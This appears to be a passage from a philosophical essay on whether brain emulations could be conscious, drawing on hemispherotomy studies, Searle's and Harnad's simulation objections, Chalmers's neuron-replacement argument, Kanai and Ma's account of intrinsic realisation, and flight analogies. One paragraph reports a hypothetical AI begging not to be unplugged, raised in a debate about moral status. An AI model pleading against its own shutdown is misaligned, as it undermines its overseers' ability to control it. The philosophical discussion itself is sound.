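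These cases show that a grown mind can survive the loss of most of its current input, its output, or both, but not that it can do without surroundings altogether. A dreamer and a paralysed patient both have a beating heart, a regulated blood supply and years of experience of the world, though a ventilator may breathe for the patient. The evidence also comes mainly from people who regained contact and could describe what had happened. If some disconnected brains have experiences but never regain contact, we have no reports from them.

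### Recordings from disconnected cortex

Some children with severe epilepsy undergo a hemispherotomy, in which surgeons cut the connections between a diseased part of the brain, often a whole hemisphere, and the rest. The disconnected tissue stays in the skull and keeps its blood supply, but it can no longer receive signals from the senses, except sometimes smell, or send commands to the muscles. The child remains conscious, supported by the other hemisphere, and can usually walk and talk. Bayne and colleagues asked whether the disconnected side might be an "island of awareness", a stream of experience that the senses don't shape and that no movement can express.

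The earliest evidence came from functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as an indirect measure of brain activity. For *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (2020), Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues scanned two boys about three years after surgery. Blood flow in the disconnected hemispheres was low, but regions that normally work together were still active together. A program trained to distinguish minimally conscious patients from unresponsive ones rated the disconnected hemispheres less likely to be minimally conscious than the healthy ones. This result is hard to interpret because the program had no category for full consciousness, and one of the boys attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages.

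Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 patients and 24 healthy people to look for the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people daydream or remember. Only eight of the patients' disconnected hemispheres were undamaged enough to analyse, and the network persisted in those eight. Bauer and colleagues consider the network necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. It can persist under general anaesthesia, and it may not even be necessary, because psychedelic drugs can disrupt it in people who are having vivid experiences.

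Electrical recordings suggest the opposite. In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, studied ten children before surgery and about 7 to 35 months after it. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large part of one in the other three. The team recorded from 19 scalp electrodes while the children were awake, and analysed at least three minutes of quiet activity from each session.

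They measured how quickly the power of the brain's electrical activity falls as its frequency rises. If P is the power at frequency f, then roughly

P(f) = A f^s

where A is a constant and s, the spectral exponent, is negative. When s is −2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter, and when s is −3, to an eighth. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow waves dominate, as they do in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. The exponent has been a good guide to consciousness even in people who can't respond, such as patients dreaming under ketamine.

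After surgery, the exponent became more negative in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. Its value lay between those for the two deepest stages of non-REM sleep, based on recordings from 44 healthy children, awake and asleep. Activity on the connected side still resembled wakefulness. Colombo and colleagues infer that awareness in the disconnected cortex is absent or reduced, but they advise caution. People woken from non-REM sleep sometimes report dreams, and some people with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, are conscious despite prominent slow waves. Activity in the disconnected cortex also differed from that of ordinary sleep, with smaller, longer slow waves and none of the brief bursts called spindles. In Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?*, Massimini says slow waves are "not watertight" as a sign of unconsciousness.

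The operation also cut the cortex off from the thalamus and the brainstem, which normally help to keep it awake, so we shouldn't conclude that it fell asleep for lack of a world. The healthy hemisphere lost its connections to the other side too, but it kept its connections to these deeper structures and did not slow down significantly. Colombo and colleagues therefore attribute the sleep to the loss of input from these structures. Hemispherotomy seems to show that cortex can't stay awake by itself, but it doesn't show what a whole brain with its own brainstem would do without surroundings.

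Researchers have also kept whole animal brains working outside the skull. In one experiment described by Bayne and colleagues, a team removed pigs' brains up to four hours after death and restored circulation and many cell functions for several hours. The team found no brain-wide electrical activity, but its solution contained a substance that suppresses neural activity, so the result shows little about what such a brain could do. Of these cases, only cerebral organoids, small structures that laboratories grow from human stem cells, have no past life in the world. Some produce electrical waves that partly resemble those of premature babies, and nobody knows whether they can have experiences.

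| Case | Signals from outside | What sustains it | Past in a world | Evidence about experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaming | Mostly blocked | Living body | Yes | Reports on waking |
| Locked-in syndrome | Largely intact | Living body | Yes | Communication by eye movements |
| Severe Guillain-Barré syndrome | Largely blocked | Living body, with medical support | Yes | Some patients' later memories |
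| Disconnected hemisphere | None, except smell in some cases | Living body | Yes | Slow waves suggest little or none |
| Pig brain outside the skull | None | Machine | Yes | Uninformative because of the drug |
| Cerebral organoid | None | Laboratory culture | No | Unknown |

We have good evidence of experience only where there is also a living body and a past in the world. This fits Cosmelli and Thompson's view, but we would find the same if they were wrong, because nobody has yet run a fair test without a body. In the Scientific American article, Bayne says he is tempted by the idea that a brain could in principle be a complete island of awareness. He also notes that many researchers think consciousness evolved to help moving organisms deal with their environments. If so, that would explain why we have it, but an organ can go on working when it no longer serves its purpose, as when a blind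 person dreams in pictures.

### Starting an emulation without a body

If engineers copied only the cortex, the closest human comparison for an emulation with no inputs is a disconnected hemisphere, and we should expect slow waves and probably little or no experience. Bayne and colleagues suggest that electrical or chemical stimulation might make up for the missing input from below the cortex in a real hemisphere. A programmer could try this much more easily in an emulation.

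If the emulation included the brainstem and thalamus, it might well wake up. Its condition would then be more like that of a patient with severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, but probably worse. A healthy body sends the brain signals about posture, breathing and blood pressure even at rest, so setting every input to zero would remove far more than a quiet room does. The emulation seems likely to hallucinate, become confused and lose the normal cycle of sleep and waking, which these patients lose as their illness continues.

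Adding arms and scenery might not be enough to prevent this. Stapleton argues in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment* that artificial systems that think as we do will have to be "internally embodied", because details of our physiology matter to thought and consciousness. Cosmelli and Thompson similarly draw on theories in which the sense of being a self depends on the brain's constant monitoring of the body. If these theories are right, simulating heartbeat and hunger may be more urgent than simulating the surroundings. For a copied adult, engineers might be able to start with fairly crude versions, since patients can remain conscious without many of the normal signals from the body.

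Running the bare brain first, as a simple test of the software, would be a bad idea if an emulation can have experiences, because it could be terrified and have no way to tell anyone. Engineers could look for signs of consciousness in its activity. One existing method, which works in patients who are dreaming or under ketamine, is to stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the response is. But *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* (2020), a reply to Bayne and colleagues, questions whether such complexity amounts to subjective experience. Researchers could check the method on dreamers because dreamers wake up and describe their dreams. To check it on an emulation, they would have to give the emulation a way to answer questions, such as a text channel, and make sure it knew how to use it.

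## The objection that simulating a thing is not instantiating it

Suppose engineers give an emulation of a woman's brain everything it might need, including a body, a world to act in and a text channel for answering questions. It behaves as she would have, and says it is conscious when asked. A critic can accept all this and still deny that it has a mind, because a simulation of a thing isn't the thing itself. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, and the critic sees no reason why a simulated brain should make anybody conscious.

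### A hurricane made of descriptions

Dennett (1978) used an early version of this comparison to defend computer simulation. In *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, he wanted to correct philosophers who thought a simulation was supposed to be indistinguishable from its original. He says that expecting to get wet near a simulated hurricane would be like cowering before the word "lion". A meteorologist types in a description of the weather, and the program returns a description of what a hurricane would do next. The swirling picture on the screen is only a convenient way to display the results. In effect, the program contains an enormous list of statements of the form "if these conditions hold, this will happen", derived from a theory of hurricanes. Writing the program exposes gaps in the theory, and running it can produce thousands of storm histories to check for implausible results.

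Dennett then imagines simulating pain in the same way. The user types that an anvil has dropped two feet onto somebody's left foot, and the program prints that the victim is jumping about on his right foot, screaming, with a tear in his eye. A sceptic complains that this covers only behaviour, so the programmer adds nerve signals, memories and distraction. The sceptic says the pain itself is still missing, so the programmer adds a line reporting a pain in the left foot, and then a detailed description of how it throbs and stabs. The sceptic still objects that nothing in the computer hurts. Dennett agrees, but points out that a computer simulating a hurricane has no low air pressure inside it either, and neither program was meant to produce the thing it describes.

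Dennett distinguishes programs that describe things from machines that do things, such as Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed blocks around. A sceptic who wants a machine that feels pain should ask for the second kind. Dennett turns the pain program into the control system of a robot that trembles, whimpers and tries to dodge falling objects. A light marked "dull throb" comes on at the appropriate moments, along with the other effects that a dull throb would have. The sceptic will say that the light isn't a pain. Dennett thinks this is unfair, because the sceptic has already accepted titanium legs instead of flesh and bone, and whatever turns on the light does everything the sceptic has asked of pain. Apparently the sceptic wanted real pain made by artificial means all along, as the chemist Friedrich Wöhler made real urea in 1828.

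Dennett uses the hurricane to show what simulations are for, not to argue that nothing a computer does could be the real thing. He regards intelligence as purely functional, like respiration, and artificial respiration is real respiration. He also admits in a footnote that the line between describing and doing isn't sharp. A program by Terry Winograd worked with blocks in an environment that existed only inside the computer, and it is hard to say whether the program moved the blocks or described their being moved.

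### Searle's fire and Harnad's planets

Two years later, Searle (1980) turned the comparison against computationalism in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He pointed out that nobody expects a simulated five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to drench us, and asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. He argued that this expectation confuses simulation with duplication, and that the mistake is the same whether the subject is cognition, love or rain.

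Searle brings in the fire and the rainstorm after presenting the Chinese room, while discussing why so many people thought a program could be enough for understanding. He thinks the idea should have seemed suspicious from the start, because computers can simulate all sorts of things besides minds. The storm illustrates a conclusion he has already argued for, so it can't replace the Chinese room argument for readers who rejected it.

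One reply is that minds differ from storms because minds and computers both process information. Searle answers that if processing information means what a person does when she thinks about a sum, using numerals that mean something to her, then a computer doesn't do it. If it means only taking something in, transforming it and putting something out, then computers do it, but so do stomachs, thermostats and rainstorms. This is a good answer to anyone who relies only on the word "information". It is less effective against a functionalist who can specify a pattern of causes and effects that brains have and stomachs lack.

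The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1993) made the objection more general in *Artificial Life*. He describes a simulation of the solar system that correctly predicts where the planets will be far into the future. Every property of the real solar system has a counterpart in the program, but nothing in the program orbits anything. Harnad calls such a program a "symbolic oracle". It resembles a book of true sentences about the planets, except that the computer keeps producing new ones. In both cases the symbols are about planets only because we interpret them that way. In his view, a program that could write letters exactly as a human pen-pal would is also a symbolic oracle, because it predicts a thinker's words without thinking.

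Harnad argues that thinking is not an exception just because nobody can observe it directly, since nobody can observe gravity directly either, and it is still missing from the simulated solar system. But he also describes a difference between minds and planets that weakens the comparison. A complete and true physical description of the solar system would leave no question about whether the planets really moved. With such a description of a person, we could still wonder why such a being has experiences at all, and strictly speaking only the person herself would know that she does. We can be sure that nothing orbits inside the computer because we know exactly what orbiting involves, but we don't know in the same way what having an experience involves.

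Harnad relies on the Chinese room to fill this gap. If a program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese, including Searle, if he memorised the rules and followed them in his head. Searle would still understand no Chinese, so the program can't be enough. Harnad accepts that a particular computer might understand Chinese anyway because of some detail of its hardware, such as being made of silicon, which Searle's argument can't exclude. If the argument succeeds, it shows only that the program wouldn't be what made the computer understand.

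### From "not automatically" to "never"

The objection can be set out in five steps:

1. A simulated storm is not a storm, and a simulated fire is not a fire.
2. Therefore, simulating a thing does not automatically produce an instance of it.
3. A brain emulation is a simulation of something that thinks and feels.
4. Therefore, an emulation does not automatically think or feel.
5. Therefore, an emulation does not think or feel.

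The argument is sound as far as step 4, because one simulated storm that gets nothing wet is enough to refute the claim that simulations always produce the real thing. But step 5 doesn't follow. Being a doctor's daughter doesn't make someone a doctor, yet some doctors' daughters are doctors.

To reach step 5, a critic needs either the stronger claim that a simulation is never an instance of what it simulates, or a reason to think that minds resemble storms in the relevant respect. No list of storms, fires and planets can establish the stronger claim, because a single exception would refute it. In *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, Reichert also rejects the inference, although he thinks it is far from obvious either way whether present-day computer hardware could support consciousness.

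### Calculation and other exceptions

Calculation is the usual exception to this objection. Suppose a laptop simulates an old pocket calculator, circuit by circuit. The simulated calculator has no plastic case, but when someone enters 17 × 23, it shows 391, and the multiplication has really been done. Similarly, a simulated chess player can win an actual game, and a valid proof by a simulated mathematician really proves its theorem.

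A follower of Searle might deny that the laptop is calculating. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes him as holding that a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation. In 1980, however, Searle allowed that his desk adding machine had calculating capacities and denied only that it had thoughts about numbers. On either view, the simulation does everything that the original pocket calculator did, because if calculating requires an understanding of numbers, the original never calculated either.

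Conscious Entities (2014), a blog about consciousness, discusses the suggestion that simulations don't produce physical realities but do seem to work for abstract things. Storms would count as physical and sums as abstract, but it is hard to know where minds belong. Unlike the number 391, which has no date or location, a headache can start after lunch and make somebody cancel a meeting.

According to Grinnell College's *Another Objection to the Turing Test* (2007), the philosopher Jack Copeland distinguishes two senses of "simulation". A simulation in the first sense lacks essential features of the original, while one in the second sense is exactly like the original except in how it came about. For example, artificial coal could be exactly like natural coal, and an artificial voice could have all the qualities of a natural speaker's. The objection assumes, without argument, that a simulated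 mind must lack something essential.

Copeland is right about this, but his examples give little reason to think a program could have a mind. Artificial coal burns and an artificial voice shakes the air, so both reproduce the physical product, which a storm simulation fails to do. Whether a simulation lacks an essential feature also depends on its purpose. A simulated calculator has everything it needs for multiplying, although it is useless as a paperweight. We therefore have to decide what is essential to a mind.

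### Organisational properties and replaced neurons

The philosopher David Chalmers has an influential answer based on organisational properties. These depend only on the pattern of causal relations among a thing's parts, meaning which parts affect which others, and how. To test whether a property is organisational, we imagine replacing the parts with ones made of a different material, keeping the pattern the same, and ask whether the property survives.

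Since computers are good at reproducing patterns, a simulation might share the properties of its original that depend only on how the parts are organised, and none of the others. The ability to multiply is an organisational property, so a calculator still multiplies if mechanical switches replace its transistors. Wetness is different because it depends on what water does to skin and cloth. If clerks replaced every droplet in a storm with a slip of paper recording its position and speed, and updated the slips as the droplets would have moved, they would preserve the storm's pattern but nothing would get wet.

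Chalmers argues that having a mind is an organisational property. For experience, his argument depends on a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, until her whole brain consists of chips. Her behaviour never changes, and at every stage she says that coffee smells as good as ever.

If she has no experiences at the end of the operation, they either vanished suddenly, when one particular chip went in, or faded along the way. A sudden loss seems arbitrary, because one neuron among billions makes so little difference. But if her experiences faded, then at some stage she barely experienced the smell of coffee while insisting, calmly and with her reasoning intact, that it was as strong as ever. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that a rational and attentive person could be so wrong about her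 own experience. He concludes that her experiences would have stayed the same.

In a companion argument, the woman has a switch that alternates between a piece of her brain and an equivalent set of chips. If the two produced different experiences, the colour she saw in a tomato might change every time she pressed the switch, and she would never notice.

The weakest premise is that she couldn't be so badly mistaken. We trust what people tell us about their experiences because we assume that the experiences help to produce the reports. But the surgeons chose chips that would make her say the same things whatever happened to her experiences, so we can't learn from her reports whether anything has faded. People can make very large mistakes of this sort. Some patients who go blind after damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. But they also walk into furniture, so something has gone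 wrong with how they function, whereas the woman functions perfectly. Chalmers's premise therefore seems reasonable, but a critic can reject it without contradiction. The critic might even say that, halfway through the operation, there was less and less of a person there to be mistaken, although she was still saying "as good as ever".

The argument also assumes that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Neurons release chemicals, grow new connections and respond to hormones, and the chip would have to do whichever of these things affect the rest of the brain. The more it has to do, the more it may have to resemble a neuron, and the less we can learn about computers from the experiment.

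Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is about a brain made of billions of chips, each acting directly on its neighbours. In an emulation on an ordinary computer, by contrast, the memory holds numbers that stand for neurons, and the processors fetch the numbers, update them and put them back. The computer may have the brain's pattern of causal relations, or only a very good description of it.

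### Which pattern the computer has

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to state the difference precisely. A machine "simulates" a brain if an observer can interpret the machine's states as states of the brain. It "implements" a computation if its physical states change as the computation requires for every relevant input. It "intrinsically realises" the computation if, in addition, those states are real divisions within the machine that affect how it responds to interference. It "duplicates" the brain if it is also made of the same stuff. They argue that simulation is not enough for consciousness and that duplication is unnecessary. If consciousness is a matter of computation, it depends on intrinsic realisation.

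Kanai and Ma require real divisions because of an objection from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. He argued that an observer could match the successive states of a rock to the steps of any program, including one that was supposed to produce a mind, so computationalism would imply that rocks think. On Kanai and Ma's account, the rock doesn't count as running the program, because the states the observer picked out wouldn't respond to interference as the program's states should.

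They illustrate the account with a system far too simple to think anything. It has two internal variables, x and y, and an input u, each of which is either 0 or 1. At each step,

x(t+1) = y(t), y(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t)

where ⊕ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. The output is x. If x and y both start at 0 and the input stays at 1, the output runs 0, 0, 1, 1 and then repeats. Several machines could produce this series, and they differ in what happens when an engineer interferes with y.

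| Machine | Correct output for other inputs? | What happens if an engineer tries to hold y at 0? |
|---|---|---|
| Two registers that repeatedly update each other | Yes | She holds one register, and the output goes to 0 and stays there |
| A chain with separate components for each time step | Yes, up to the length of the chain | She has to hold a different component at every step |
| A table listing the output for every series of inputs | Yes | She can't, because nothing in the table does the job of y |
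| A recording of one series of outputs | No | She can't, for the same reason |

Someone who saw only the inputs and outputs could never distinguish the registers from the table, or from a long enough chain. But only the registers include a lasting component that does the job of y, so only they realise the original's full internal structure. If consciousness depends on this kind of feedback within the brain, an enormous table that talked exactly like a person would have no mind, but an emulation with real internal feedback might have one.

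Kanai and Ma then prove that if some feature of consciousness depends only on a system's intrinsic causal structure, and a machine realises the same structure as a brain, then the machine has that feature too. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. The result is useful mainly because it gives critics a definite task, which is to find a relevant part of the structure that the emulation lacks. But the emulation's supporters would find it equally hard to show that the structure is there. Kanai and Ma don't claim that all simulations are conscious or that any existing computer qualifies.

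No real emulation would match a brain exactly, so they add a version for near matches: if the two structures differ by less than ε, the experiences differ by less than Lε, where the constant L measures how sensitive experience is to structure. If L is small, a slightly inaccurate emulation would feel almost as the original did. However, nobody knows how to measure either distance, and if experience can disappear abruptly when the structure changes slightly, no such L exists. The formula expresses the hope that approximate emulation is good enough but gives no reason to believe it.

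The account is also hard to apply to real computers. In the example, y has its own register. In a laptop, the number that stands for a neuron's voltage moves between memory and processor and may end up in a new location. Depending on how we group the hardware, this looks like either one lasting component or a succession of them, as in the chain. Kanai and Ma leave open whether an ordinary computer could pass.

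A further difficulty concerns parts that never do anything. The philosopher Tim Maudlin imagined a machine, Olympia, that goes through a fixed series of steps, with extra machinery attached that would take over if the inputs were different. If the inputs never differ, the extra machinery never moves. It still turns a replay into something that would respond correctly to other inputs, but it seems odd that it could also make a mindless device conscious. Kanai and Ma reply that the attachment doesn't count, because a component has to help produce the system's present state. This seems right for Olympia, but some neurons in a brain may also stay silent for long periods, so the rule needs to specify how recently a part must have been active.

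### Reasons for putting minds with storms

Searle thinks that a mind depends on the causal powers of the brain. He accepts that Martians made of different materials might think, but only if those materials also have the power to produce thought. On his view, simulating a brain doesn't by itself produce thought, just as simulating lactation doesn't produce milk.

Searle imagines a man operating a system of water pipes to show that simulating a brain's activity would not reproduce its powers. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in the brain of a Chinese speaker. The man opens and closes valves following a program, and correct answers in Chinese come out at the other end. Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man, the pipes, nor the two together understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives a more technical version of the point. Machines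 made of different materials can run the same program, so a specification of the program necessarily leaves out the brain's biological powers.

A simulation of a brain does leave out the brain's causal powers, but this matters only if minds depend on them, and Searle didn't identify which powers are needed in his 1980 paper. His comparison with milk also favours his side, because milk is a substance. Dennett notices that we often talk about pain as if it were a substance. For example, doctors judge a dose of morphine by how much pain it has to kill, and if the pain suddenly disappears, the same dose may poison the patient. But pain may be better described as a process or an activity. A simulated cow gives no milk, but it is much less clear that simulating an activity always leaves the activity out, since simulating a calculation doesn't.

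Harnad's reason is transduction, the conversion of physical energy into signals or of signals into physical effects. A system that really sees has to convert light into signals. Suppose that Searle does the work of such a system himself, as he did with the Chinese program. If he works only from the camera's output, he has left out the part of the system that converts the light, so his failure to see proves nothing. If he looks at the scene instead, he does see. Harnad therefore thinks that the Chinese room can't show that a robot with sensors is mindless.

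Searle disagrees. He imagines himself locked inside a robot, where he receives Chinese symbols that happen to come from its camera and sends out others that happen to move its arms. He still understands nothing. Harnad could reply that Searle is again only part of the system. But even if seeing requires light, it doesn't follow that experience does, because people have visual experiences when they dream with their eyes shut.

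Integrated information theory is much more specific about what a computer lacks. It holds that consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another and on how far the whole has effects that its parts would not have separately, not on what program the parts are running. Kanai and Ma report an argument by Findlay and colleagues that an ordinary computer could simulate another system with complete functional accuracy and still not have the same experiences. The theory therefore explains why a simulated brain might be like a simulated storm, since in both cases the computer's physical structure is nothing like that of the original. A machine whose physical connections matched the brain's might be conscious, even if it weren't made of biological tissue.

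Kanai and Ma agree that the relevant structure must belong to the system itself, but they question the theory's method for finding it. Its supporters analyse a computer by treating individual hardware elements as the basic units, but some combination of elements might capture the machine's organisation better. The theory also includes an "exclusion" rule, under which a system can be conscious at only one level of detail, the level at which its parts form the most unified whole. If that level is the hardware, a simulated brain running on it can't have experiences of its own, though without the rule it might. Kanai and Ma don't claim to have shown that the rule is false. Whether a simulated brain is conscious could therefore depend on a rule that we can't test by observing the simulation's behaviour.

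Another approach, defended by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, is a form of biological naturalism, on which consciousness may require features of living tissue such as metabolism, chemical signalling and an organism's constant effort to stay alive. This is reasonable because brains don't separate computing from staying alive as neatly as computers separate programs from power supplies. A neuron short of energy soon starts to fire differently, whereas a laptop gives the same answer when its battery is half empty.

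Kanai and Ma answer that anyone who thinks metabolism matters should say what it contributes. If its role is to regulate the activity of neurons, a simulation could include it. If consciousness requires actually burning fuel to stay alive, a simulation can't meet that requirement, because simulated sugar provides no energy. Seth's supporters need a reason to prefer the second account. The fact that every being we know to be conscious is alive isn't enough, because every one of them also has a brain with roughly the right organisation.

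Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, argue that we may unplug an AI that begs to keep existing if the only alternative is to unplug a premature baby, because the AI isn't conscious. In their view, the idea that minds don't depend on any particular material is a metaphysical assumption, not a scientific discovery. Their alternative, "Biological Idealism", treats experience as fundamental and a living, self-maintaining body as the necessary sign of a conscious subject.

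The argument depends on separating experience as how things feel from experience as the process of living through something. Someone who loses a toe under anaesthetic undergoes the loss in the second sense while feeling nothing. Bekkers and Ciaunica identify consciousness with the second sense, so on their view a computer that isn't alive can't be conscious. But the storm objection was about whether an emulation would feel anything. They reply that feelings in a machine would be so unrelated to ours that we would need a different word for them. Perhaps we would, but if an emulation felt something terrible when its simulated foot was crushed, that would matter whatever we called it. They also accept that the evidence alone can't decide between rival metaphysical views, and they prefer theirs for its coherence and simplicity.

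### The objection without a theory of mind

Even without these theories, the objection establishes step 4. If an emulation matched its original perfectly, that alone would not prove that it had a mind. Anyone who thinks it has one needs a reason to believe that minds are more like sums than storms, and anyone who denies it needs a reason to believe the opposite.

The answer may also differ from one mental ability to another. Dennett cites the philosopher Keith Gunderson, who observed in the early decades of artificial intelligence that programmers had succeeded with thinking but mostly failed with feeling. Gunderson suspected that feeling would require new kinds of hardware, not just better programs. If he was right, an emulation might really solve equations and plan a holiday, just as the simulated calculator really multiplies, but feel no pain when it stubbed its toe.

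Suppose engineers move an emulation from an ordinary computer to a machine whose physical connections resemble those of a brain. According to computationalism, the move makes no difference to the emulation's mind. According to integrated information theory, it may make the emulation conscious for the first time. If consciousness requires a living body, the emulation probably feels nothing on either machine. But it behaves the same on both, and gives the same answer when the engineers ask how it feels. A simulated storm makes nothing wet on either machine, so comparing the emulation to one can't help the engineers decide which theory is right.

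## What simulated flight is used to show about machine minds

People on both sides of the dispute appeal to flight. Some say that aircraft prove a machine could think without resembling a brain, while others say that a simulated aircraft proves a simulated brain could not think at all. They are making different arguments, and there are at least four:

- The design argument. Aircraft fly without flapping their wings, so a mind may not need a brain's design.
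- The copying argument. A faithful simulated bird flies correctly in simulated air, so a faithful copy of a brain should behave as the brain did, even if nobody understands how it works.
- The theory argument. Engineers could work out how to build an aircraft by simulating one, so a simulation could contain a complete theory of thinking without doing any thinking.
- The passenger argument. A simulated aircraft carries nobody anywhere, so a simulated mind is not a mind.

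Each argument pairs flight with something different.

| Argument | Flight stands for | The flying thing stands for | Air stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Intelligent behaviour | A machine that works unlike a brain | The problems it has to solve |
| Copying | Behaving as the original would | A brain emulation | A simulated body and world |
| Theory | Thinking | First a computer model of a thinker, then a robot built from it | The real world |
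| Passenger | Having a mind | A brain emulation | Unclear |

### Wings without feathers

Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, use the design argument to persuade other computer scientists to stop trying to imitate people. Early inventors put beaks on their flying machines and tried to make the wings flap. Hayes and Ford think this was sensible at first, because nobody knew how birds stayed up and the beak might have been essential for stability. But flapping wings, which appear in Leonardo da Vinci's notebooks, still appeared in a 1911 textbook on aircraft design, eight years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight.

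The Wrights divided the problem of flight into parts, such as lift, sideways stability and the ratio of power to weight, and solved them one at a time. They used box kites, launch catapults and vertical fins, none of which birds have. Aerodynamics then helped people understand birds. A gull's wing is too complicated to suggest the idea of an aerofoil, but once engineers had discovered aerofoils by experimenting with artificial wings, they could recognise one in the gull. Hayes and Ford hope that computer science will do the same for thinking, by supplying principles that apply to both brains and machines.

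They also imagine a Turing test for flight, in which a judge sees only how something flies and has to decide whether it is a bird. An aircraft that can fly at three times the speed of sound would fail because it can't land on a branch. Ford (2019) repeated the comparison in a talk, saying that Turing's game had misdirected artificial intelligence, just as feathers and flapping had once misdirected aviation.

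Hayes and Ford suspected that human conversation might always be too subtle for computers. Large language models now pass versions of Turing's test, and they run on artificial neural networks that are very different from nervous systems, which "aren't wired up like that at all", the historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025). This supports the design argument, at least for conversation. But the models learned to converse by imitating what people write, so imitating human behaviour, though not the structure of the brain, turned out to be more useful than Hayes and Ford expected.

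The history of aviation also gives some support to people who want to copy the brain. *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* points out that the Wrights studied birds at length, and that their aircraft had wings, which a blimp does not. The Wrights copied the wings but not the feathers. Anyone who applies the design argument to minds has to decide which parts of the brain are like wings and which are like feathers. For an ability such as conversation, engineers can test whether a part is needed by leaving it out and seeing whether the machine can still converse. They can't do this for experience, because there is no agreed way to tell whether a machine has any.

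The design argument also comes up in forecasts. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argues that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build, because evolution tends to produce complicated and mysterious things even where a simple design would work nearly as well. This is a good reply to somebody who relies only on the brain's complexity, but it doesn't show that a simple design for a mind exists. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that many early flying machines seemed to have enough lift and engine power but failed because nobody knew how to control them. He asks whether AI might also be one change of perspective away from success. It might be, but the Wrights' contemporaries could not have told how many new ideas they still needed from the history of failed flying machines.

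### Looking like a bird and being a copy of one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, has a more general objection to this kind of reasoning. He argues that copying one feature of a thing is not enough reason to expect the copy to behave like the original. Someone who builds a machine with flapping wings because birds flap and birds fly shouldn't be surprised when it doesn't fly. Yudkowsky compares him to an alchemist who coats lead with lemon glaze because gold is yellow. His main targets are people who expected artificial neural networks to be intelligent because they looked like brains.

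Yudkowsky suggests asking the builder to explain the machine without mentioning the thing it resembles. The Wrights could have said that their wings would hold the aircraft up by pushing air downward as it moved forward, an explanation that doesn't depend on birds. Someone who says that a computer will become intelligent once it matches a brain's operations per second usually can't explain why without referring to the brain. Resemblance may still be a good source of guesses. A mathematician who notices that two problems look alike can try the same method on both, then check the proof.

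One reader replied that this criticism doesn't apply to a sufficiently precise model, since an accurate enough simulated bird would fly correctly in a simulated environment. The reader added that simulations of the retina and the auditory cortex had already given the expected results, so an accurate simulation of the whole brain should produce intelligence. This is the copying argument, which relies on the simulation matching its original step by step, rather than sharing one conspicuous feature with it, as a flapping machine does with a swallow.

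Yudkowsky accepts that if two processes are nearly identical throughout, including their internal structure, we can come close to proving things about one from the other. But he warns that a single difference may ruin the inference, because two runs of the same program can give completely different outputs if one bit of the input has changed. Programs are often that fragile, but brains work despite their own noise, so a copy of a brain would not need to be perfect. Its makers would still have to know which imperfections were harmless.

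It is much easier to find out what a simulation needs when the original is a swallow than when it is a brain. We know the physics of air and feathers well, and if the simulated swallow stalls at the wrong speed, an engineer can look for the cause. Another contributor to the same discussion agreed that brain copying would succeed eventually, but only if researchers were willing to abandon ethics and run defective copies of people to debug them. They also doubted that anyone had ever reproduced a useful biological function just by copying neurons, without understanding how the circuit worked.

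Shiu's model of the fly brain is now a partial counterexample, because it successfully predicted which neurons trigger feeding. But biologists already knew which neurons detect sugar and which move the mouthparts, so they knew where to put the signal in and where to look for the result. Nobody could make a similar list of input and output neurons for a person's sense of humour.

If copying does work, it gives us a simulated person who behaves as the original would have, which leaves open whether she feels anything.

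### Harnad's engineers

Harnad made the theory argument in 1989, in a reply to Searle. He imagined that people had invented computers before aeroplanes, and knew a good deal of aerodynamics but not enough to build a working plane. The engineers put everything they know about lift and drag into a program, then test designs and materials on simulated planes instead of building and crashing real ones. When a design finally flies well in the simulation, they build it, and the prototype takes off at the first attempt.

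A successful maiden flight would answer anyone who had dismissed the project because simulating isn't flying. The simulation never flew, but it must have contained all the principles that mattered, or the prototype would probably have crashed. Harnad says the simulation and the aircraft are equivalent for the purpose of understanding the mechanism. He thinks Searle underrated simulation by treating it as shallow mimicry, although he agrees with Searle that a simulated plane can't fly and a simulated mind can't understand.

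Harnad also thinks a simulation is informative only until somebody has built the real thing, and trivial afterwards. That seems too strong, because people can build something that works without knowing everything about it. Aircraft manufacturers, for example, still use simulations to find out how an aircraft they have built would behave with ice on its wings.

In the version about minds, researchers write a program that models how people perceive, remember, talk and move. When it works, they use its principles to build a robot. Harnad would count the robot as a success if it could do everything a person can do in the world, not just hold a typed conversation. In *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012), he requires it to keep this up for a lifetime. He says such a robot would fully explain human behaviour, whether it worked by computation or in some other way.

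But building the robot would not test the theory as fully as a maiden flight tests an aircraft design. When the prototype takes off, everybody on the airfield can see that it is flying. Harnad distinguishes three things a brain does: it produces behaviour, it has its own internal activity, and it feels. Other people can observe only the first two, so a successful robot would confirm the theory of behaviour but leave open whether the theory had also captured feeling.

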